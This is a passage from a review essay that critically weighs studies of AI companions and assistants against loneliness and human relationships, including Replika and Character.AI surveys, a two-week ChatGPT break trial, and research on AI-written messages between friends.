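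That last result is unusual because most trials show at best that a chatbot makes people feel better, while here students felt closer to a community of people. The trial also ran longer than the others in this section and tested a product designed to help, whereas Fang's used an ordinary ChatGPT model. De Freitas counts the result as evidence that a companion can serve as the secure base described in attachment theory.

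Still, feeling connected to a university is different from having more friends there. A student might feel warmly towards a university for providing an app, even one they rarely use. Comparing an intervention with nothing also favours the intervention, since only the students with the app had a reason to expect to feel better. A journal or a weekly email from a counsellor would have been a harder test, as the chatbot in the two-week texting experiment did no better than a one-sentence journal. De Freitas acknowledges that studies of this kind rarely compare companions with other forms of support.

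He also counts the Princeton trial as evidence for a secure base, because people who anthropomorphised Replika reported more benefit to their relationships. The word-game results make this weak evidence. Guingrich and Graziano describe a smaller study with a result in the same direction as the campus trial's. Chandra and colleagues (2025) encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for five weeks, and the participants came to like spending time with other people more.

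### What a month of paid chatting can miss

De Freitas objects that Fang's trial has no group without AI, and AI Frontiers reports that Fang would like future studies to include one. The objection is fair, but what a trial can show depends on what its control group does with the time. Assigning word games controls for the routine of a daily task on a screen. Comparing chatbot users with people who are assigned nothing measures the total effect of being given an app, including the attention that comes with it. Comparing them with people who text a classmate tests whether people would do better to spend the time on each other, and only the two-week experiment has done that. People in a control group can also get the technology for themselves, as in the HomeNet research.

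The outcome measures may also miss some changes. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) argues that people who spend less time with others may lose social skills long before they feel lonely. For example, someone who takes every complaint to a chatbot gets less practice at listening to friends. All four online trials also relied on participants' own reports about their human bonds. The researchers did not ask friends or partners, who might notice a change first.

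Averages can also hide people who do badly. Kirk's team classified 23% of their participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person will develop this pattern for every 11 who have emotional conversations with a friendly chatbot instead of policy debates with a cold one. But these people are hard to identify in advance. Guingrich and Graziano grouped their Replika users by measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health, and the more vulnerable group reported no greater impact. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with weaker social ties were no more affected by sycophancy. General samples contain few people in severe distress, however, and Fang has suggested specifically recruiting people with severe loneliness or depression.

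The largest gap in these studies is that most participants were paid to talk to a chatbot they had not chosen, and many had no wish to continue. Four weeks after the Princeton trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had used it again, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing. This is reassuring about how addictive Replika is for the average person, but it is weak evidence about people who download it because they want a companion. *The User-In-Context Framework* describes interviews in which Replika users reported growing trust and told the chatbot more about themselves over time, while Kirk's participants felt less understood by theirs as the weeks went by. Few people assigned a companion will become devoted to it, so researchers who want to study devoted users have to find people who already are.

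## A year with AI companions: studies of existing users

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Stanford researchers emailed randomly chosen Replika users and surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the app for more than a month. Replika was then much simpler than today's companions, combining GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with scripts, some written by clinical psychologists. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether Replika displaced the students' human relationships or "stimulated" them, meaning it helped students form new relationships and improve existing ones.

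Students who used Replika described in their own words how it had affected their relationships, and the researchers sorted the answers by hand. Among 976 of the students, 23% described stimulation, 8% described displacement, and 69% reported neither. Among the other 30, who had said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, 37% described stimulation and 13% described displacement.

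Stimulation was about three times as common as displacement, but this is weak evidence that Replika helped. As in the Princeton trial of Replika, participants had to guess how their relationships would have gone without the app. Help is also easier to notice than displacement. A student will remember that Replika helped her word an apology to her sister, but she has no way of knowing which friends she would have made if she hadn't stayed in to chat. The survey also included only people who had used Replika for at least a month, so it missed those who quickly gave it up because it was useless or was taking over their evenings.

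On a standard questionnaire, 90% of the students counted as lonely, compared with 53% who reported loneliness in earlier surveys of American students, and 43% counted as severely or very severely lonely. Even so, 90% felt that they had medium or high support from other people. Maples and colleagues could not tell whether loneliness had led the students to start using Replika.

### Who turns to Character.AI for company

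Another Stanford team has studied users of Character.AI. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the site for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. The researchers also persuaded 237 participants to donate chat histories, which came to 464,687 messages. (The university's own account, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), gives 244 donors.)

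Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with their favourite one. In the donated chats, users sought emotional or social support in 80% of sessions, and 68% of sessions included romantic role-play. Donors chose which conversations to share, so these percentages may not be typical. Still, people clearly use Character.AI for companionship much more than they say when they have to pick one reason.

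About 60% of the participants were in a relationship, and single people were slightly less likely than the others to give companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots. The number of close friends and relatives participants could confide in mattered more consistently than whether they had a partner. Those with fewer were a little more likely to come for companionship, and they told the chatbots more about themselves.

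People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on a seven-point well-being scale than people who used them as intensely for other reasons, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. The researchers also identified companionship use from participants' own descriptions and from the chats they donated, and found it was linked to lower well-being in both cases.

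More intense use, by contrast, was associated with better well-being. The intensity score combines time spent chatting and agreement with statements such as "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots". Among people who came mainly for companionship, however, heavy and light users had about the same well-being. Zhang and colleagues accurately describe this as a stronger negative link between companionship and well-being at high intensity, but the gap widens because, among people with other motives, heavy users reported better well-being than light users.

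The result for self-disclosure is more worrying. Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, those who confided in them more had lower well-being, while among other users, those who confided more had slightly higher well-being. However, this pattern depends on roughly 130 people, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship use from participants' descriptions instead. Distress may also explain both the confiding and the low well-being. Of the conversations with the most personal disclosure, 61% concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts, and people with suicidal thoughts will have low well-being whether or not they tell a chatbot about them.

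Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey cannot separate these explanations, but Stanford HAI says that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". It also says that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with few close ties. The published regression implies the opposite, at least for intensity alone. An increase of one standard deviation (SD) in intensity was associated with well-being about 0.36 points higher for people with a small social network and 0.14 points higher for people with a large one. Zhang and colleagues interpret these figures as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefit of having friends, but the figures fit equally well with heavy use helping people who have few friends.

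Zhang and colleagues found that people with few close ties had lower well-being, and that the difference was about as large among people who used chatbots for companionship as among everyone else. If companions could stand in for friends, the difference should be smaller among companionship users.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, at the MIT Media Lab, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found no direct link between amount of use and loneliness. Their statistical model accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness, and its useful predictors included neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), social network size and problematic use. Time spent with a chatbot may therefore matter less than a user's personality, social network and ability to stop, although some users may have lost that ability through heavy use.

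### Loneliness first, or chatbots first

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn tried to find out which comes first, loneliness or turning to AI for companionship, by surveying adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the 2,149 participants were 40 years old on average and that half of them lived in Britain. In each survey, they said how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

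Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. So these are mostly ordinary adults who sometimes talk to a chatbot about their lives, unlike the Character.AI users.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated participants felt from other people, and with a broader measure, called social connection, of how connected they felt in general. Because they surveyed participants four times, they could test whether each measure predicted chatbot use four months later, and whether chatbot use predicted each measure.

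| Measure | Do lonelier people use chatbots more four months later? | Are people who use chatbots more lonelier four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

Loneliness predicted later chatbot use on both measures, while chatbot use predicted later loneliness on only one. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier.

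Dunn thinks the measures disagree because one is more stable than the other. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says that feelings of emotional isolation come and go, whereas social connection is closer to a person's self-image, which a few months of talking to a chatbot should not transform. This is plausible, because a harmful effect would be hard to detect if scores barely changed between surveys.

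But the disagreement could also mean that the harmful effect isn't real. Answers to a single question are noisier than answers to a longer questionnaire, and testing two measures in two directions makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory, meaning that it looked for patterns worth testing and did not test a prediction made in advance. Another team would need to find the same pattern in new data before we could rely on it.

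The surveys weaken one alternative explanation, that an event such as a breakup both makes people lonely and leads them to use a chatbot. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moving home, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. People who had been through a breakup felt less connected four months later, but neither they nor people who had been through other major events used chatbots more. A slower change could still explain the link between loneliness and chatbot use. For example, a depression that deepens over the year would make someone feel isolated, and might also make it easier to talk to a chatbot than to a friend.

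Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys. All the data on chatbot use and loneliness were self-reported.

### Time with other people

If chatbots do make people lonelier, the most obvious reason would be that they replace time with other people. Zhang and colleagues tested this by surveying Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. They recruited 1,182 people for the first survey under the same rules as in their earlier study. The samples in the two studies have almost identical proportions of men, women and single people, so many participants probably took part in both. The two Stanford studies therefore should not count as independent evidence.

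Of the 439 people who returned after a year, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The other 331 had become somewhat more attached, and the number of them who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. A year later, they also used chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more than lighter users did, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had done so at the start. Each additional standard deviation in intensity of use in the first survey nearly doubled the odds that someone was still using chatbots in the second. So some people who come to Character.AI for entertainment may end up relying on it for company.

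In the second survey, participants estimated how long they had spent talking with other people in person each day over the past week, on a six-point scale from less than ten minutes to more than three hours. Zhang and colleagues then estimated how much of the link between chatbot engagement and well-being could be explained by this time. In the table, the first column of numbers is the difference in time with others, in SDs, for each SD of chatbot engagement. The next column is that difference multiplied by the link between time with others and well-being (about 0.14). The last column is the link between chatbot engagement and well-being when time with others is held constant.

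| Type of engagement | Time with others in person | Effect on well-being through that time | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Companionship | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 (not significant) |

An effect of 0.02 SD is tiny. The well-being score averages answers to six questions on a seven-point scale, and an effect of this size is about the same as one user in six answering one of the six questions one point lower. This is the effect for a full SD of extra engagement, which is a large difference between users.

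In Zhang and colleagues' data, less time with other people accounts for less than a third of the link between intensity of chatbot use and lower well-being, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. The part of the link that runs through time with others is about 0.02, and the remaining part is 0.06. The remaining part is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it is zero. The data fit a small effect from spending less time with others, alongside a larger, uncertain link that this does not explain.

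Timing is a more serious problem, because the figures for chatbot use, time with others and well-being all come from the second survey. When the researchers used chatbot engagement in the first survey to predict well-being a year later, they found no significant direct link (−0.03 for intensity). They also simulated use between the surveys by blending the figures from the beginning and end of the year. The link with lower well-being kept its direction but weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier figures. They present this as a sign that the result is robust, but it also means that the link is strongest when chatbot use and well-being are measured at the same time, which is when it is hardest to tell which causes which. Displacement could still be real if its effects fade quickly, so that only recent use matters. In that case, people who gave up chatbots should soon recover.

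It is also odd that intense use went with higher well-being in the earlier study and lower well-being in this one. Some people give high ratings to almost any statement, whether it is about their life or their chatbots, and this habit alone could make intense users look happier in a single survey. The later analysis removes much of this effect by adjusting for how happy people were a year before, so the negative link is probably more trustworthy.

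The loss of 63% of the participants makes all of this less certain. Most could not be contacted because about 60% of the original group had left Prolific, the website the researchers used to recruit them. In the first survey, the people who came back were already less happy and used chatbots less intensely, and more of them were single. This is probably why average life satisfaction was lower in the second survey (4.4 out of 7, against 5.0), so the drop is not evidence that Character.AI made its users less happy.

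Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout by using each person's answers in the first survey to estimate their chance of returning, then adjusting the results. But the correction can't account for what happened to people after that survey. Some may have dropped out because they became absorbed in their chatbots, and others because they found new friends and lost interest in both the chatbots and the surveys. All of the participants were adults, although much of the public concern about Character.AI is about minors.

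### Grief, breakups and rehearsal

Surveys that begin after people have started using a chatbot cannot show what their lives were like before. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Aalto University in Finland and other universities, avoids this problem by using old posts on Reddit, a large discussion site. The researchers found people who wrote about "my Replika" and collected everything each person had posted in the year before and the year after first appearing in a Replika forum.

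The researchers could not assign people to Replika at random, so they looked for similar people who did not use it. The three comparison groups were people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, people who posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals. The researchers used each person's posts from the earlier year to estimate how likely that person was to be a Replika user, based on how often they posted, which words they used and how much distress they expressed. They then compared people with similar estimates. This left 1,984 Replika users and about 5,700 to 6,800 people in each comparison group. The researchers compared how much each group changed from one year to the next, so that permanent differences between the groups would not distort the result.

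Among Replika users, the share of posts that a program classified as lonely rose by about half a percentage point relative to the comparison groups. The program had been trained on posts from a forum for lonely people. Posts resembling those in forums about depression and suicide also became more common by comparison. Replika users also wrote more about other people and relationships, which Yuan and colleagues consider a good sign.

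The rise in lonely posts is relative to the comparison groups. Judging by the average changes that Yuan and colleagues list, lonely language barely changed among Replika users and fell in all three of those groups. If the groups were alike, Replika may have kept people lonely who would otherwise have recovered. But the Replika users may have had lasting reasons to be lonely that did not show in their earlier posts.

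Two features of the data could exaggerate the effect. Only the second year includes posts from the Replika forums, where people often explain that they were lonely and wanted company. A program that searches for words about loneliness would count even a post saying that Replika had cured someone's loneliness. Many of the posts also date from 2023, when Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play and distressed many of its users. Grief over a changed companion is a real harm, but a different one from losing touch with friends.

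Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls the study one of the first to examine the long-term causal effects of companions. Yuan and colleagues are more careful in the paper, saying they cannot rule out the influence of other events in users' lives at about the same time.

Their interviews with 18 American users of companion apps suggest that such events are common. Many had started during a period of loneliness, grief or a breakup. One man whose girlfriend had died chose a celebrity on Character.AI to play his girlfriend, because the character was as positive as she had been. If many people start using Replika after a loss, we would expect them to write lonelier posts in the following year even if the app had no effect.

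This seems to conflict with Folk and Dunn, who found no rise in chatbot use after a breakup. However, they followed a broad sample of adults, while Yuan's team interviewed people who already used companions. If two in a hundred people downloaded a companion app after a breakup, average chatbot use would hardly change, but those people could still make up a large share of the app's users.

Some of the interviewees used their companions to prepare for conversations with people. One man kept running out of things to say to a friend, so he found a fictional character who resembled her and tried out what he wanted to tell her. Others practised a difficult conversation with their boss. Dunn tested this kind of rehearsal in an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI,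 while the others talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Chatbots can therefore help people talk to each other, at least when people use them for that purpose and already have someone to talk to.

For other interviewees, the chatbot seemed to make human company less attractive. A young woman with a partner said she no longer saw the need for friends because "Replika is enough for me". She had tried to put people first, but it never worked, and she ended up in bed chatting with Replika. One man's family and friends complained about how much he used chatbots. Another user found that most people reacted badly when she told them about her chatbot, which gave her a reason to keep quiet about it and see less of them. Talayeh Aledavood, a co-author of the study, thinks constant support from a companion makes human relationships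 seem more demanding, so people eventually stop reaching out.

AI companions that act as coaches or guardians may harm people's relationships more than romantic ones do. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorted the companions described in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums into ten roles, such as soulmate, philosopher and coach. Posts about romantic companions more often described strong attachment, but posts about coaches and guardians more often described damage to daily life and offline relationships. Perhaps a companion that gives practical advice can take over more of what friends and parents used to do. The researchers inferred all of this from what people chose to post, though, and for the Character.AI forum they used only posts with many votes, which probably favours dramatic stories.

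Some people in the interviews believe a companion has replaced their friends, but interviews can't show how many friends they would have had without it. The young woman who found Replika enough may have been withdrawing from people before she downloaded it. The most direct test would be to take the chatbot away from some randomly chosen users and see whether they spend more time with other people.

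## Two weeks without AI assistants

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon ran an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. The participants mostly used AI for work rather than for company. About 85% said that productivity was their most frequent use, and only 3.2% of their past chats concerned relationships or personal reflection.

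Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI sites. It also checked the recent conversations on each person's ChatGPT account, including those on a phone, so the researchers could catch anyone who used ChatGPT elsewhere. The researchers relied on participants' honesty about using other assistants on other devices. Among those who completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had fully kept to their break.

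### Why take AI away

The three- and four-week trials gave people a chatbot, so they covered the first weeks of a new habit. Suppose an accountant usually asks the colleague at the next desk how to word an awkward email to a client. In her first month with ChatGPT she may ask both. After two years she may no longer think to ask the colleague, and the two may hardly talk. A month-long trial with beginners would miss this change. Taking ChatGPT away from the accountant might reveal it, because she would have to ask someone again.

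*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Dora Zhao, who led the study, as saying that the team wanted to understand the effects of sustained use.

The experiment can't show what people's social lives would be like if AI assistants had never existed. Someone who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks knows that it will come back and can put off some tasks until then, and their friends and colleagues still have it.

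The design comes from research on social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from before the 2020 American election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid about a quarter of them to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week.

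Having the control group take a short break too makes the two groups more alike. If its members had carried on as usual, only the other group would have felt that they were in a study about giving something up, and they might have reported feeling better because they expected to. The groups might also have dropped out at different rates, and only one would have experienced any effect of simply breaking a routine.

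Zhao's trial compares two weeks without AI with a single day without it, so it measures only the effect of the 13 extra days. If one day off already helps, the trial understates the benefit of the full two weeks.

Some kind of comparison group is still essential. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), 11 South Korean office workers kept diaries during four days without AI models. Such diaries can record what people miss and when, but not whether they would have been just as lonely in an ordinary week.

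### Less lonely, but no happier

During the two weeks, participants who stopped using AI assistants for the whole period met more people in person, spent more time socialising and reported more social support than those who stopped for one day. The table shows how the two-week group differed from the one-day group on other outcomes, in standard deviations (SDs).

| Outcome | At the end of the two weeks | Two weeks after that |
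|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Mood | No significant difference | +0.08 (not significant) |
| General well-being | No significant difference | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Sense of autonomy | No significant difference | +0.18 |

The fall of 0.10 SD at the end of the break would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, and the fall of 0.16 SD two weeks later would move them to about the 44th. The published statistics imply margins of error of about 0.09 SD for the first estimate and 0.13 SD for the second, so the later figure is compatible with anything from the 49th percentile to about the 38th. These estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the benefit grew after people went back to AI.

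These effects are small compared with those of programmes designed to reduce loneliness. *Tackling social disconnection*, a review of reviews, cites an analysis of 54 studies in which such programmes lowered loneliness by 0.47 SD on average in the short term, and by 0.29 SD among adults aged 26 to 64. Cutting down on social media may also have a larger effect. *Digital bridges to social connection* combines five trials in which young people did this, and their loneliness fell by 0.24 SD, although the margin of error just includes zero. But most people in Zhao's trial had not set out to become less lonely, and they changed only their use of a work tool.

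Zhao's team detected no change in mood, but they could easily have missed an improvement as large as the fall in loneliness. They had 500 participants at the end of the break, and two weeks later the margin of error on mood was about 0.14 SD. By comparison, Allcott's team needed thousands of participants to detect that six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 SD.

The two groups did not differ significantly in time spent working, and the group without AI socialised more. If people normally spent the time AI saves them with friends, those without it should have worked longer and socialised less. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* notes that the researchers did not establish whether people without AI did less work or worse work in their working hours. If they did, the time that AI normally saves them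 probably goes into more work.

### Asking people instead

Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to displacement, in which people lose a reason to talk to someone when an assistant answers a practical question. After the break, some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. Others instead described being less distracted or more present in conversations.

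Only 7.7% of the written responses explicitly mentioned asking people for help that would otherwise have come from AI, while 42.3% described little or no change in social life. The respondents in that 7.7% can't plausibly account for the whole fall in loneliness. If only they had become less lonely, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 1.3 SD on average, far more than programmes designed to reduce loneliness achieve, to produce the overall average fall of 0.10 SD.

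Either many more people asked for help without mentioning it, or something else also reduced loneliness. People rarely remember asking a colleague a quick question, and the survey questions were about changes in social life in general, so many may not have thought of such exchanges. The researchers' exploratory mediation analysis suggested that more socialising and greater satisfaction with it might explain part of the fall in loneliness, but people may also socialise more because they feel less lonely.

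Other evidence supports the idea that AI reduces requests for help. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 American office workers to imagine doing tasks for a presentation due that day, with or without AI. After each scenario, the workers rated on a five-point scale how much they would want a particular colleague's feedback.

| Task | Change in wish for a colleague's feedback when AI had helped |
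|---|---|
| Brainstorming | −0.41 |
| Checking the work | −0.26 |
| Seeking reassurance | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Looking up information | −0.12 (not significant) |

The pattern makes sense because workers said they would rather not bother colleagues with factual questions anyway, so AI had few such conversations to replace. Several also thought a colleague's reassurance was hard to replace. Brainstorming, one of the examples Zhao's participants gave, is something people do together and AI also does well.

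Chow's team also varied whether colleagues could see the worker's conversation with the AI. Workers were 0.31 points less willing to ask for help after using AI privately than after using it in a shared workspace. This gap is larger than the average drop from using AI at all (0.24), which implies that using AI in a shared workspace reduced willingness only slightly. Workers explained that in a shared workspace, a colleague already knows the background and can see that they have tried. The design of an assistant may therefore matter as much as whether workers use one. However, the workers were rating imaginary situations, and people may ask for help more or less often than they predict.

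Real students describe something similar in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Man and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities. One missed the camaraderie of struggling through an assignment with friends, but said that "if GPT has been able to solve it, then we're not gonna ask". Another, who never used AI herself, said that when she asked friends for a hint, they sent her code from ChatGPT. A third said that anyone who admits to struggling will probably be told to ask ChatGPT.

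So AI can replace the person who gives help as well as the conversation, even for someone who has stopped using it. In Zhao's trial, participants stopped using AI while the people around them kept using it. When a participant asked a colleague for ideas, the colleague may have typed the question into ChatGPT, and colleagues had no new reason to bring their own questions to participants. If a whole office stopped using AI, people would ask and be asked more often, and the effect on loneliness might be larger, though some workers might find the interruptions exhausting.

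### Reasons for doubt

Dropout was uneven even though the control group also took a short break. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group had left, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The difference in bonuses probably explains much of this gap, since the two-week group could earn $80 for completing the break, while the one-day group's bonus was $5.71. In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, the dropout gap was only about two percentage points.

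If the people who left the one-day group were mostly busy and sociable, those who remained would be lonelier than average, and the break would seem more helpful than it was. If lonely people were more likely to leave, it would seem less helpful. Zhao's team adjusted for dropout using what participants had reported before they left, but nobody knows how the missing people felt afterwards. Dropout could bias the follow-up, with 442 people, even more.

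Participants also knew which group they were in, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. People paid to go two weeks without AI may well suspect that the researchers hope it did them good. But if participants had only been trying to please the researchers, we would expect their mood and well-being scores to improve too, and those did not change significantly. OpenAI paid part of the participants' compensation through a research grant, but it had no incentive to find that its product makes people lonelier, and Zhao and colleagues say it had no role in the study.

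The reports of more socialising deserve more suspicion. In earlier research, people who gave up Facebook reported spending much more time offline. But when Allcott's team tracked phones directly, they found that about three quarters of the time people saved by leaving Facebook went to other apps, as did all of the time saved by leaving Instagram. Zhao's team had no comparable record of time spent with people. Participants did report in daily surveys how many people they had met and how long they had socialised, which should be more accurate than recalling a whole fortnight.

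The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, three times as large as the one they found. They could detect a smaller effect because their main analysis used every answer participants gave to the repeated loneliness questions, but they had preregistered a simpler comparison of scores at the beginning and end. They report that this comparison gives estimates of similar size and direction. That is reassuring about the estimate but less so about its statistical significance, because a p-value of 0.03 can easily rise above 0.05 when the method changes.

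Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not among those who used it more each day. This is puzzling, because if AI displaces human contact, we might expect the heaviest users to benefit most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effect builds up as people come to rely on AI in more parts of their lives. Early users may also differ from later ones in their jobs or personalities.

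Daily use may be a poor measure of displacement. A programmer who spends two hours fixing code with ChatGPT might otherwise have worked alone with a manual, while someone who asks it one question about dinner might otherwise have called their mother. Researchers would need to know which questions people would have asked someone else. The trial was also too small to compare groups of users reliably, since it could barely detect the average effect.

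It is harder to explain why the benefit lasted. If AI use makes people lonelier by replacing everyday conversations, loneliness should rise again when they resume it. In the follow-up survey, people from the two-week group said they were using AI less than the control group, but logs of their ChatGPT use showed no significant difference. Perhaps they stayed in touch with some of the people they had reconnected with, or kept calling people about things they could have asked ChatGPT. By then they also reported a greater sense of competence and autonomy, so the break may have made them more confident about managing without AI. However, the autonomy result was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

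### From companions to ordinary assistants

Before this trial, most research on AI and loneliness was about people who talk to chatbots for company. Dolan cites a large analysis that found only 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT were about relationships and personal reflection. If practical use also displaces human contact, the effect could reach people who would never consider having an AI friend, and laws or design rules for companion apps would not address it.

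Zhao's team does not recommend giving up AI, since people benefit from it in other ways. They suggest that assistants should encourage contact between people, for example by helping a team work together. An assistant could also mention that a colleague has dealt with the same problem. It is unknown whether people would follow such a suggestion when the assistant can answer immediately.

The trial provides little evidence about companions, however, because it recruited people who used ChatGPT mainly for work. The evidence that sustained companionship use reduces time with others remains correlational, as in the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues. The mechanism may not apply to companions either. An office worker without ChatGPT can ask a colleague, but someone who talks to a Replika partner every evening may have nobody else to talk to. Losing the companion might lead that person to look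 for company, or leave them lonelier than before.

A trial with companion users would also be riskier to run. Losing a single feature distressed many Replika users in 2023, and some students credited the app with stopping them from attempting suicide. Before blocking access for two weeks, researchers would need to exclude anyone who depends on a companion in a crisis, so they would learn least about the people who most need one.

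## AI-written messages and AI advice between friends and partners

People also use AI in relationships they already have. Someone might ask ChatGPT to write a birthday message to a friend, or tell it about a quarrel with a partner and ask who was right. This can change what two people say to each other and how they see each other, even though the AI doesn't replace either of them.

Researchers call messages between people that an AI system has written, changed or suggested AI-mediated communication. The label effect in the earlier experiments lowered people's opinion of an AI partner, whereas here the words arrive from a friend, and knowing about the AI can lower people's opinion of the friend. (The term covers work messages too, and *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) applies it to teachers' feedback and their messages to parents.)

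### Suggested replies between strangers

Smart replies, short suggested answers that the user sends with one tap, were the first kind of AI-mediated communication to reach large numbers of people. In 2017 they already made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail, according to *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built a messaging app and recruited 219 pairs of strangers from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each pair had to agree on three ways the site could better handle unfairly rejected work. The app randomly gave Google's smart replies to both people, one of them or neither, and nobody knew whether their partner had them.

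Smart replies made up about 14% of the messages, and people who had them sent 10% more messages per minute. The researchers couldn't force anyone to tap a suggestion, so they estimated the effect of using smart replies by comparing people whose partners happened to have them with people whose partners didn't. People rated partners who used more smart replies as more cooperative and friendlier.

The suggestions were probably warmer than what people would have typed, but the evidence is mixed. In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, some people got only cheerful suggestions and others only unfriendly ones, such as "No you are not". The unfriendly suggestions made conversations 0.35 standard deviations more negative than the cheerful ones did. However, Google's own suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions.

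After the first experiment, Hohenstein's team explained what smart replies were and asked people how often they thought their partner had used them. The more often people suspected their partner of using them, the less cooperative and friendly they rated that partner, even after the researchers adjusted for the partner's actual use. This is only a correlation, and someone who found their partner curt may have concluded from this that a machine wrote the replies.

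Their guesses were also poor. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so actual use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in suspicion. Some people therefore probably got a worse rating for help they had not used.

### The effort behind a message

Friends have more reason to care who wrote a message than strangers discussing a pay dispute do. In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance*, Liu, Kang and Wei (2023) asked 208 people to imagine a close friend who offered them support, gave them advice or celebrated their birthday, either alone, with help from AI or with help from another person. When the friend had used AI, participants thought the friend had made less effort, and they were less satisfied with the friendship and less certain of where they stood in it.

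Help from another person did about as much damage as help from AI, with no significant differences in perceived effort, satisfaction, uncertainty or how appropriate the help seemed. People may therefore object to a friend handing over the work, whether to AI or to another person. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, also links the negative response more to outsourced effort than to AI itself. But each group had only about 69 people, so the margin of error on the difference between AI and human help is about a third of a standard deviation, and one could still be noticeably worse than the other.

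Perceived effort may have little to do with real effort. Bingjie Liu, who led the study, has since argued that people often put more work into refining an AI-assisted message than into writing alone, according to Ohio State University's *Researcher Spotlight*. Someone might spend half an hour revising ChatGPT's draft of a condolence letter, and a friend who learned that ChatGPT was used would still see a shortcut.

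How people judge AI use also depends on the task. In six preregistered studies, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025, *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*) asked 3,935 British participants to judge people who used AI for tasks such as computer code, schedules, apologies, love letters and wedding vows. Participants saw those who used it for personal messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, but judged those who used it for code or schedules much more mildly. The harsher judgments for personal messages remained even when the person finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and was honest about it.

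So participants seem to care about more than lost effort. Claessens and his colleagues think outsourcing a personal task also suggests that the person cares less about what the task represents. In *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, Collins mentions a newlywed who wrote on Reddit that she was deeply hurt to discover her partner had used ChatGPT for his vows.

### What a labelled message reveals

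The AI label makes a thoughtful person look less kind, perhaps because recipients take it as a sign of coldness or because they learn less about the sender from a message that AI helped to write. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations in two studies with 399 people in total, reported in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*.

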